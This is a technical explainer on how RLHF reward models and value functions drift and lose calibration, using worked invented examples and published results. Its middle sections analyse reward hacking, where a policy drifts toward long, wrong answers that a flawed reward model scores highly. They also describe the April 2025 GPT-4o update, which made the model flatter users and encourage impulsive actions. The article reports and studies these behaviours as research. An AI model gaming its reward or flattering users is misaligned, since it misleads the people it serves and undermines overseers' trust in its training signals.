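# How reward models and value functions lose accuracy and calibration during long RLHF training

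## Background: the learned reward and the learned value in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes language models using people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is needed because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, and credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the current method.

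Many RLHF runs use two learned predictors. The reward model scores a finished response in place of a human judge. The value function, or critic, predicts that score from a partly written response. Over a long run, both can lose accuracy and calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The causes differ because the two predictors have different roles in a training step.

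Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the language model can give only two responses. Response *a* is "Air scatters blue light more than red light", and response *b* is "The sky reflects the sea". (All scores and probabilities below are invented.) The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. In each training step, the policy generates one of the two responses and the reward model scores it. The training software then subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the model at the start of training. The advantage is this penalized score minus the policy's expected penalized score on the prompt. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

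### Learning a score from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking of K responses yielded K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The reward model was a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

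To get from pairs to a number, the method assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives *a* a score of 2.0 and *b* a score of 0.5, the gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that a labeller prefers *a*. Training lowers the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

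The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the labeller picks *a* and 1.70 if the labeller picks *b*. When the labeller picks *b*, the gradient pushes the two scores towards each other.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that shifting the scores by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the penalised objective below. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

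The human preferences that a reward model learns to predict are also noisy. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Most of the comparisons showed responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so figures like these describe a reward model's accuracy at the start of a run, on text similar to its training data.

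### The penalty and the policy it aims at

The policy then trains to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of each nat. In practice the software usually spreads the charge over the response: at every token, a word or piece of a word, it subtracts β times the log ratio for that token, and at the last token it adds the reward model's score.

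Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the learned score still rises while a more trusted measure of quality falls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a closely related reason, which is that the penalty keeps responses near the samples on which the reward model was trained. As a side effect, the total penalty tends to be larger for longer responses, because its expected value at each token cannot be negative. According to *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), this could keep a model from learning to write out long reasoning.

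The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy gives *a* 40% and *b* 60%, and β is 1, the weights are 0.4 × e^2.0 = 2.96 and 0.6 × e^0.5 = 0.99, so the ideal policy gives *a* about 75% and *b* about 25%. The reward for *a* is then 2.0 minus a penalty of 0.63, and the reward for *b* is 0.5 plus a bonus of 0.87, because *b* has become rarer than under the reference policy. Both come to 1.37, so moving probability from one to the other gains nothing. For a real model, Z(x) takes too much compute to calculate, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that Z(x) cancels, which lets a policy train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.

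The ideal policy depends heavily on β. At 0.5 it would already give *a* 93%. Published coefficients are often far lower. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to overoptimize against. With the invented scores above, a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds in favour of *a* by e^30, or roughly ten trillion. That figure is only illustrative, because reward models differ in scale and a run may not reach the ideal policy. But because the score difference is divided by β in the exponent, a small β makes the policy depend on small differences in score, including mistaken ones.

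### What the critic forecasts

Whether a score of 0.5 is good depends on what else the policy would have written. The critic provides this comparison by estimating, for any partly written response, the reward to expect if the current policy completes it. Suppose the policy writes *a*, which scores 2.0, 40% of the time and the other response, which scores 0.5, 60% of the time. Ignoring the penalty, the exact value of the prompt before any response is written is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The value becomes 2.0 once the policy has written "Air", because only *a* can follow, and 0.5 if it has written "The" instead.

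If training then moves the policy to 75% and 25%, the reward model's scores for *a* and *b* stay the same, but the correct forecast at the prompt rises from 1.1 to about 1.6. The critic's target therefore changes with every policy update, whereas a frozen reward model keeps the same target but has to score a changing mix of responses.

The critic trains alongside the policy, minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Ouyang et al. and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* both initialized the critic from a copy of the reward model. If the implementation applies the KL penalty at each token, the critic must also predict future penalties.

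From the critic's forecasts comes the temporal-difference (TD) error, the amount by which each new token changes the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In this formula, s_t is the text before token t, V is the forecast, r_t is the reward at that token and γ is a discount on later rewards. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) sets γ to 1 and gives a reward only at the end. The TD error is then the change in forecast from one token to the next and, at the last token, the final score minus the last forecast. For example, response *a* can be split into three pieces, "Air", "scatters blue light" and "more than red light". If an imperfect critic forecasts 1.1 at the prompt, 1.4 after the first piece and 1.8 after the second, and the final score is 2.0, the TD errors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

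How should the software credit the word "Air"? Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a weighted sum of the TD errors from that point on, known as GAE:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the sum is 0.9, the final score minus the first forecast. With λ = 0, only the first TD error counts, and "Air" gets 0.3. With λ = 0.95, it gets 0.86. The true advantage is 0.9, because "Air" leads with certainty to a score of 2.0. So at λ = 0, "Air" loses two thirds of its credit because the critic's forecast of 1.4 is too low.

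In general, with λ = 1 and no discounting, an inaccurate critic adds noise to the policy update but does not bias it, because its forecast only serves as a baseline to subtract. However, the estimate then depends on a single sampled ending, which varies by chance. Lowering λ reduces this noise by relying more on the critic's forecasts. The lower λ is, the more the critic's errors can bias the update. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise, because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased update can settle on a poor policy however many samples it gets.

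The update itself commonly follows proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO samples a batch of responses and makes several passes over it. For each token it takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and under the policy that wrote the batch, and maximises

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

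With ε = 0.2, if "Air" starts at a probability of 0.40, raising it above 0.48 brings no further gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the average score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping limits each round of updates relative to the policy at the start of that round. The method relies on the KL penalty to limit the total change over hundreds of rounds.

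### A group average in place of the critic

A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that a reward that arrives only at the last token also makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

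Suppose the policy writes five responses, two of them *a* and three *b*. Their mean score is 1.1, which in this case equals the exact value of the prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.73, so each *a* gets an advantage of 1.22 and each *b* gets −0.82. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean score of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. Each *a* then gets 2.0 − 0.875 = 1.125 and each *b* gets 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75.

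*Back to Basics* (2024) likens the leave-one-out average to a "parameter-free value-function" that the software re-estimates at each training step, so it cannot become outdated as a critic can. However, the method requires sampling several responses to each prompt (the DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question). It also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the decisive word "Air" gets no more credit than the words after it.

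Neither method corrects errors in the scores, and GRPO's division can hide a change in their scale. If the reward model scored *a* at 0.20 and *b* at 0.05, a tenth of the earlier values, the probability it gives to *a* being better than *b* would drop from 82% to 54%, but the GRPO advantages would not change.

### Checkers, and where learned rewards remain

On some tasks, the trainer can drop the reward model too. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the language model's final answer with the correct one and return 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains this way and also omits the KL penalty. One reason for the penalty no longer applies here, because the program does not need to have seen similar responses before.

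The decision to use GRPO is separate from the choice between a learned reward model and a rule-based checker. *DeepSeekMath* itself ran GRPO with a learned reward model, and a trainer can also pair a checker with PPO and a critic. But GRPO and checkers are used together so often that the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as a method that needs no estimated reward model.

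Checkers work for only a narrow range of tasks. No simple program can grade an explanation of why the sky is blue, for example. On hard problems, a checker often returns 0 for every response in the group, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) write in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that checkers are limited to final answers in mathematics and unit tests in code. They report that developers still use learned rewards for proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most alignment training, and that Bradley-Terry models are the default among learned rewards that output a single score.

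Agnihotri and Kapoor's account of other developers suggests that they have changed the form of learned rewards more than they have abandoned them, though the account is second-hand and both work for FuturixAI, which built the judge model their paper promotes. In their reading, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training R1 on reasoning tasks because of cost and because policies learn to exploit them. For V4, DeepSeek replaced the single-score reward model with a generative one that follows a written rubric. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so the judge changes as the policy trains. Moonshot used rubric-based self-critique for Kimi K2 and, for Kimi K3, a judge that ranks candidate responses in a tournament of paired comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report from these projects on whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

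## What drift means when the reward model is frozen

In many RLHF runs, the reward model does not change. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, describe a setup that runs four models together. Only the policy and the critic are trained, while the reward model and the reference policy just compute outputs. A frozen reward model's accuracy can still fall during a run, because accuracy is an average over responses and the policy's responses change as it trains.

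Suppose that every response to a prompt is of one of three kinds. Kind A is a short, correct answer, kind B is a correct answer with a useful explanation, and kind C is a very long answer that sounds learned and is wrong. Their true rewards, meaning the scores that careful human judgement would give them, are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model gives them 1, 2 and 3, so its only mistake is about C. As training proceeds, the policy writes the three kinds in different proportions (all the numbers are invented):

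| | Start | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A / B / C | 60% / 35% / 5% | 25% / 60% / 15% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Mean score | 1.45 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| Mean true reward | 1.30 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| Ranking accuracy | 82% | 54% | 11% |

Ranking accuracy here is measured on pairs of responses of different kinds. The reward model ranks A and B correctly and gets every pair with C wrong. At the start, an A–B pair has a relative frequency of 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21, against 0.03 for A–C and 0.0175 for B–C, so the reward model ranks 0.21/0.2575, or 82%, of pairs correctly. Late in the run, the three frequencies are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.18, and accuracy has fallen to 11% even though the reward model's parameters have not changed.

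The scores change the proportions through the formula for the ideal policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this policy as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. With β = 0.4, tilting turns shares of 60%, 35% and 5% into 5%, 35% and 60%, close to the late policy in the table. A test on the starting policy's responses gives C a weight of only 5%, although the trained policy's quality depends mostly on how the reward model scores C.

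### Frozen, retrained and continually trained predictors

In research on changing data streams, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, from actual drift, in which the correct output for a given input changes. For a reward model, the inputs are responses and the correct outputs are human judgements. Policy training changes only the responses, so a frozen reward model faces virtual drift, where "virtual" means only that the correct judgement of any given response stays the same.

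If the developer retrains the reward model during the run, the score of a given response can change as well. Suppose retraining late in the run corrects the score of C from 3 to 0. Accuracy rises from 11% to 100%, and the mean score falls from 2.50 to 0.70 even though the policy is as good as before. A reward curve that spans the retraining therefore combines scores from two different scales. The developer can separate the effect of retraining from the effect of policy changes by scoring the same responses with both versions of the reward model.

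The critic trains at every step and is subject to actual drift, because the value it should predict changes with the policy, as in the blue-sky example. If the developer froze the critic, its predictions would become wrong even for partly written responses whose value it had predicted exactly. When a frozen reward model has scored a response correctly, that score stays correct unless people's judgements change.

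### Overfitting, reward hacking and changing preferences

An overfitted reward model does well on its training comparisons and worse on new ones of the same sort, so testing it on held-out comparisons reveals overfitting. This test does not detect drift, because in the A/B/C example, accuracy on held-out pairs from the starting policy stays at 82% however far the policy moves.

Kutalev and Markoff measured how much less accurate a reward model can be on their own model's responses than on held-out data. Their first reward model, trained on responses from other language models, including GPT-4, Llama and Mistral, agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs from their own model. They then trained a second on data in which the better response was longer as often as it was shorter. On held-out summaries from that dataset, its accuracy was 78% when the better summary was longer and 59% when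 it was shorter. On summaries from their own model, its accuracy was 72% and 34%. For translation, accuracy when the better response was shorter fell from 78% on the held-out data to 37% on their own model's responses.

This shift was between different language models, not between two stages of a run. Two responses from the same model may also be harder to tell apart, but harder pairs alone would only pull accuracy towards 50%, so an accuracy of 34% suggests that the reward model relied on length, and that length was a worse guide to quality in the new responses.

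*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. In the A/B/C example, the correlation is 0.35 at the start, so the score qualifies as a proxy. Midway, ranking accuracy has dropped to 54% but the true reward has risen from 1.30 to 1.45, so the reward model has drifted but the policy is not reward hacking. Late in the run, the correlation is −0.75 and the true reward has fallen to 0.70, below the initial 1.30, so the policy is reward hacking.

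Responses can also change without much drift. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 answers from a 100-step run against an answer key that their reward had not used. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, even though the answers changed and grew longer. The run was short and the result covers only questions with checkable answers, but it shows that distribution shift need not make a reward model less accurate. Whether it does depends on whether the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

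A change in human preferences can make a reward model wrong about old responses as well as new ones. A developer can test for such a change by asking labellers to judge the original comparisons again. Labellers often disagree anyway, so the new choices are evidence of a change only if they differ from the original ones by more than the usual disagreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each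 looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI gave no weights for the signals, but an example with invented weights shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid reply gets 1.0 from the primary signal and 0.4 from the user-feedback signal, while a flattering reply gets 0.2 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.34. If the weights change to 0.35 and 0.65 while both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.61.

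On OpenAI's account, the main cause was a change of objective rather than drift, and the policy learned what the new objective rewarded. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) does call this sort of change "criterion drift", though, because the learning criterion changes while the data stay the same. The user-feedback signal may even have predicted users' ratings accurately. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is a badly chosen target, which would be a problem from the first training step.

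Drift may have made matters worse if, as the policy became more agreeable, it moved towards replies that the primary signal scored less accurately. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of each signal's accuracy over the run, so it neither supports nor rules out this possibility.

The case also shows that tests can fail to detect a bad reward. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the update. But the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could have had the same bias as the new reward signal. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the update even though some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

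### Why the best fit can change with the policy

The A/B/C example simply assumes that the reward model is wrong about C. Would enough training data have prevented the mistake? Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that in general it would not. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reward model trains on pairs of responses from the starting policy. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those pairs, θ°.
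2. Each later policy update needs scores for responses from the current policy. The best parameters for that purpose are the ones with the lowest average loss on the current policy's pairs, θ*.
3. By definition, θ° cannot have a lower loss on the current policy's pairs than θ*. The losses are typically equal only at the first update, when the current policy is still the starting policy.
4. The policy update depends on the scores, so the errors of θ° carry over into it. More comparisons from the starting policy do not help, because they lead back to θ°.

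They conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training.

Suppose that responses of kinds A, B and C have lengths of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and that the reward model can only multiply length by a weight w. Labellers choose between responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by the true rewards. On the starting policy's pairs, the best weight is about +0.33, because most pairs of different kinds compare A with B, and B is both longer and better. With this weight, the reward model scores C highest, although C has the lowest true reward. On the late policy's pairs, the best weight is about −0.93, because most of them include C. A weight of +0.33 ranks 11% of the late pairs correctly, while −0.93 ranks 89% correctly. More comparisons from the starting policy would only make the estimate of +0.33 more precise.

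Now suppose that the reward model has a separate adjustable score for each kind. The starting policy writes C only 5% of the time, but unlimited data still contain unlimited comparisons with C. Training then recovers the true rewards, apart from an irrelevant constant, and the same scores are the best fit for the late policy. So θ° and θ* are equally good, and the argument no longer applies.

So the conclusion also depends on the premise that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Ackermann and colleagues state this premise and attribute overoptimization to covariate shift (a change in the inputs but not in the correct answers) under misspecification.

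Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that if a model can represent the truth, an ordinary maximum likelihood fit to the old data is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. They argue that large modern models nearly meet this condition. Their theorem covers models with a fixed set of parameters and enough data, under several technical conditions, so it does not settle whether the same result holds for a language model with billions of parameters.

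Some misspecification would also remain even with a larger network, because a Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single number. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when different people care about different qualities, no three numbers can reproduce those preferences. The scores that fit best then depend on how often each pair occurs, which changes as the policy changes.

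### What limited data add

Real reward models train on a limited number of comparisons, so they can be wrong about rare responses even if they could represent the true reward. Suppose the starting policy writes C only 0.1% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs, about two would compare C with another kind of response. Under the Bradley-Terry probabilities in the example, a labeller prefers C to A 27% of the time. If the labeller chose C over A in both comparisons, the reward model could easily give C a high score.

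Ge and colleagues showed that, with n comparisons, the error on new inputs is at most proportional to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are matrices that measure how much one comparison reveals about the parameters, on the old inputs and on the new ones, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a reward model with a separate score for each of A, B and C, the trace is 2 if the policy does not change and about 4.4 if it moves from the starting shares to the late ones. It would therefore need roughly 2.2 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, a modest cost compared with the failure of the length-based reward model, which no amount of data from the starting policy can repair.

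Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit on the error that holds whether or not the reward model can represent the truth:

|mean score − mean true reward| ≤ C · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the responses it trained on, and C measures how far the current policy has moved from them. If p is the old share of each kind of response and q is the new share, C is the square root of the sum of q²/p. In the A/B/C example, C is 2.73 and √L is 0.67, so the mean score can exceed the mean true reward by at most C√L, or 1.83. The actual gap is 2.50 − 0.70 = 1.80, which is close to the limit because the reward model's only error is on the kind of response that became much more common.

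For real language models, the limit is usually too loose to be useful. C is at least e^(KL/2), so a policy 10 nats from the training distribution has a C of at least 148. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, where the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. At 10 nats, the limit is therefore informative only if the typical training error, √L, is below about 0.007. It shows how distribution shift can amplify small errors, but it does not predict how large the errors in a particular run will be.

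The prompts can shift as well as the responses. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward models that score individual reasoning steps often perform poorly on hard questions because they are typically trained on easier ones.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels on the current policy's responses would address both misspecification and missing data, but they are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. Each pair has the weight

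w = (π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)) / (π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x))

where π is the current policy and π₁ the starting policy. This is importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift. In the A/B/C example, an A–B pair from the starting policy gets a weight of 0.14, an A–C pair 2, and a B–C pair 10.3. Weighted in this way, unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would give the length-based reward model its correct late weight of −0.93.

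The method alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model. After each retraining, it measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, because the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. The software also resets the critic, because its old forecasts no longer match the new reward model's scores.

A small experiment tested the idea under conditions that match the theory. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward had many peaks and valleys, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent them all. As the policy trained against the first reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. When the reward model was retrained with full importance weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

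Full weights are impractical for language models because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. The ratios between two policies can therefore be enormous, and a few comparisons would then dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues also prove an error limit for their method that is proportional to the largest weight. They therefore flattened the weights by raising them to a power η, and used η = 0.001 in their main experiments.

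This flattening makes the weights nearly equal. In the A/B/C example, a B–C pair counts 72 times as much as an A–B pair with full weights, but only 1.004 times as much with η = 0.001. In a language model, a pair that had become less likely by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43, would still keep about 90% of its weight. A second adjustment caps the ratio at 10 before the flattening, so no weight can exceed about 1.002.

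For a response of 106 tokens, taking the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios means raising the full ratio to the power 1/106, or about 0.0094. Ackermann and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that η = 0.001 roughly corresponds to this mean, but that exponent is about nine times smaller, so it flattens the weights about nine times as strongly. The theory gives a reason to use the full ratio, and their setting keeps so little of it that experiments are needed to show whether the weights still help.

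### How much of the gain comes from the weights

In their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced human judges with a learned gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. It labelled about 278,000 pairs for training and was also used to evaluate the final policies. On TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, they trained the open model Pythia 1B and measured how often its summaries beat the reference summaries. The starting model won 17.8% of the time. Over three runs, the average win rate was 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% for the full method with two retrainings.

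Win rates also rose for the other models they tried, although each of those figures comes from a single run. On TL;DR, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and from 64.9% to 79.8% with Pythia 6.9B, for which they used GRPO. With Pythia 2.8B it rose from 47.3% to 75.4%, but the PPO baseline was weak there, well below the 64.8% that Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) reached. On short chatbot tasks the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B on TL;DR rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method adds little training time, with a run taking 653 minutes instead of 549.

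Because the full method changes several things at once, Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately, with one run each on Pythia 1B:

| Variant | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points. The full method gained 9.0 points with one retraining and 12.1 with two, which is 1.1 and 4.2 points more. The 1.1-point difference is between single runs and could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between runs in the main experiment was 1.7 to 2.9 points.

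Drift alone does not easily explain the gain from moving the reference. Moving it lets the policy get further from the responses the reward model was trained on, which should make the frozen scores less reliable. Yet the gold win rate rose by almost 8 points, so the penalty seems to have been keeping the policy from improvements that the original reward model could still detect. A smaller β in ordinary PPO also raised the gold score, but not as high as the full method did.

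Part of the remaining gain may come from retraining itself. Even if every comparison has the same weight, a newly trained reward model can make different mistakes from the old one, and the policy has not yet adapted to them. A run with equal weights (η = 0) would separate this effect from that of the weighting, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report one. They compared four values of η in runs with one retraining, using a slightly different version of Pythia 1B. The win rates were 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. A strong effect of the weights should have produced a clearer pattern, since η = 0.03 applies far more of the correction than η = 0.001.

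Earlier work on neural networks gives another reason to expect a small effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights affected predictions early in training, but for most weightings the effect disappeared after enough passes over the data. A network that classifies every training example correctly does not have to get some examples wrong to get others right. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same early effect in image networks, and a lasting effect in a linear model that could not separate its training data. The weights therefore matter most for a reward model that cannot fit its comparisons, a condition the theoretical argument also requires. They might still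 affect a large reward model if training stops early.

In the experiments, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining it more often, although in theory it needs a new fit after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the critic, whose error was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset.

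## What it means for a reward model to be calibrated

Ranking accuracy measures only whether a reward model gives the higher score to the response people prefer. A Bradley-Terry reward model also implies a probability. A score difference of 2, for example, implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 65% of the time, the model ranks the two responses correctly but is overconfident. This error can affect the policy because training uses the size of score differences as well as their sign.

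### Calibration of pairs and of single responses

A reward model has pairwise calibration if its score differences predict how often people prefer one response to another. Among all pairs in which it gives the first response an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that response 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the two-item case of calibration for rankings. They prove that calibration for complete rankings implies calibration for pairs, but not the reverse. In one counterexample, all six orderings of three items are equally likely, but a model gives two opposite orderings a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. All six probabilities are wrong, yet they still give each item the correct 50% chance of ranking above any other.

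In pointwise calibration, the score for a single response lies between 0 and 1 and gives the probability that the response is correct, so 70% of the responses with a score of 0.7 should be correct. This requires a yes-or-no standard of correctness, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. Pairwise calibration does not guarantee pointwise calibration, because a Bradley-Terry reward model can predict preferences perfectly while its scores are around 10 on one prompt and around −3 on another.

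Both kinds of calibration differ from ranking accuracy. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that any increasing transformation of the scores preserves the ranking but can change the calibration. A system that only picks the highest-scoring response therefore does not need calibrated scores.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers, and an answer key shows which are correct (the numbers are invented):

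| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against the reward model's score. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies below the diagonal because the model is overconfident about those answers, and the point for 0.2 lies above it.

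The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers at each score. Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.11. Real scores take many values, so the software first sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share correct.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a score of 0.9, each correct answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong answer 0.81. Over all 100 answers the average is 0.238.

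A reward model can have an ECE of zero even if it cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In the example, 55 of the 100 answers are correct. If a reward model gave every answer a score of 0.55, all the answers would fall into one bin, where the average score and the share correct are both 0.55, so its ECE would be zero. A third measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This reward model's AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because every pair is a tie.

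| | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.11 | 0.238 | 0.68 |
| Scores changed to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.68 |
| A score of 0.55 for every answer | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The constant score has the worst Brier score because the Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. For the original scores, the Brier score is the sum of the average squared gap, 0.019, and a remainder of 0.219 that recalibration cannot remove. Because of this remainder, the Brier score, unlike ECE, usually stays above zero even when calibration is perfect.

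For pairwise calibration, *RewardUQ* (2026) includes each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. A reward model that gives every response the same score then assigns a 50% probability to the first response being preferred, which is true for exactly half the entries, so its pairwise ECE is also zero.

In the A/B/C example, the reward model's only mistake is to score long, wrong answers highest. Its pairwise ECE is 0.11 on the starting policy's responses and 0.54 on the late policy's, assuming that labellers choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by the true rewards. ECE rises and ranking accuracy falls because pairs with a long, wrong answer become more common.

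### The policy's confidence in its own answers

Some research on calibration in RLHF is about the probabilities a language model assigns to its own answers, which can change independently of the reward model's calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B for 750 GRPO steps with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it. Confident wording could add up to 0.5 to the reward.

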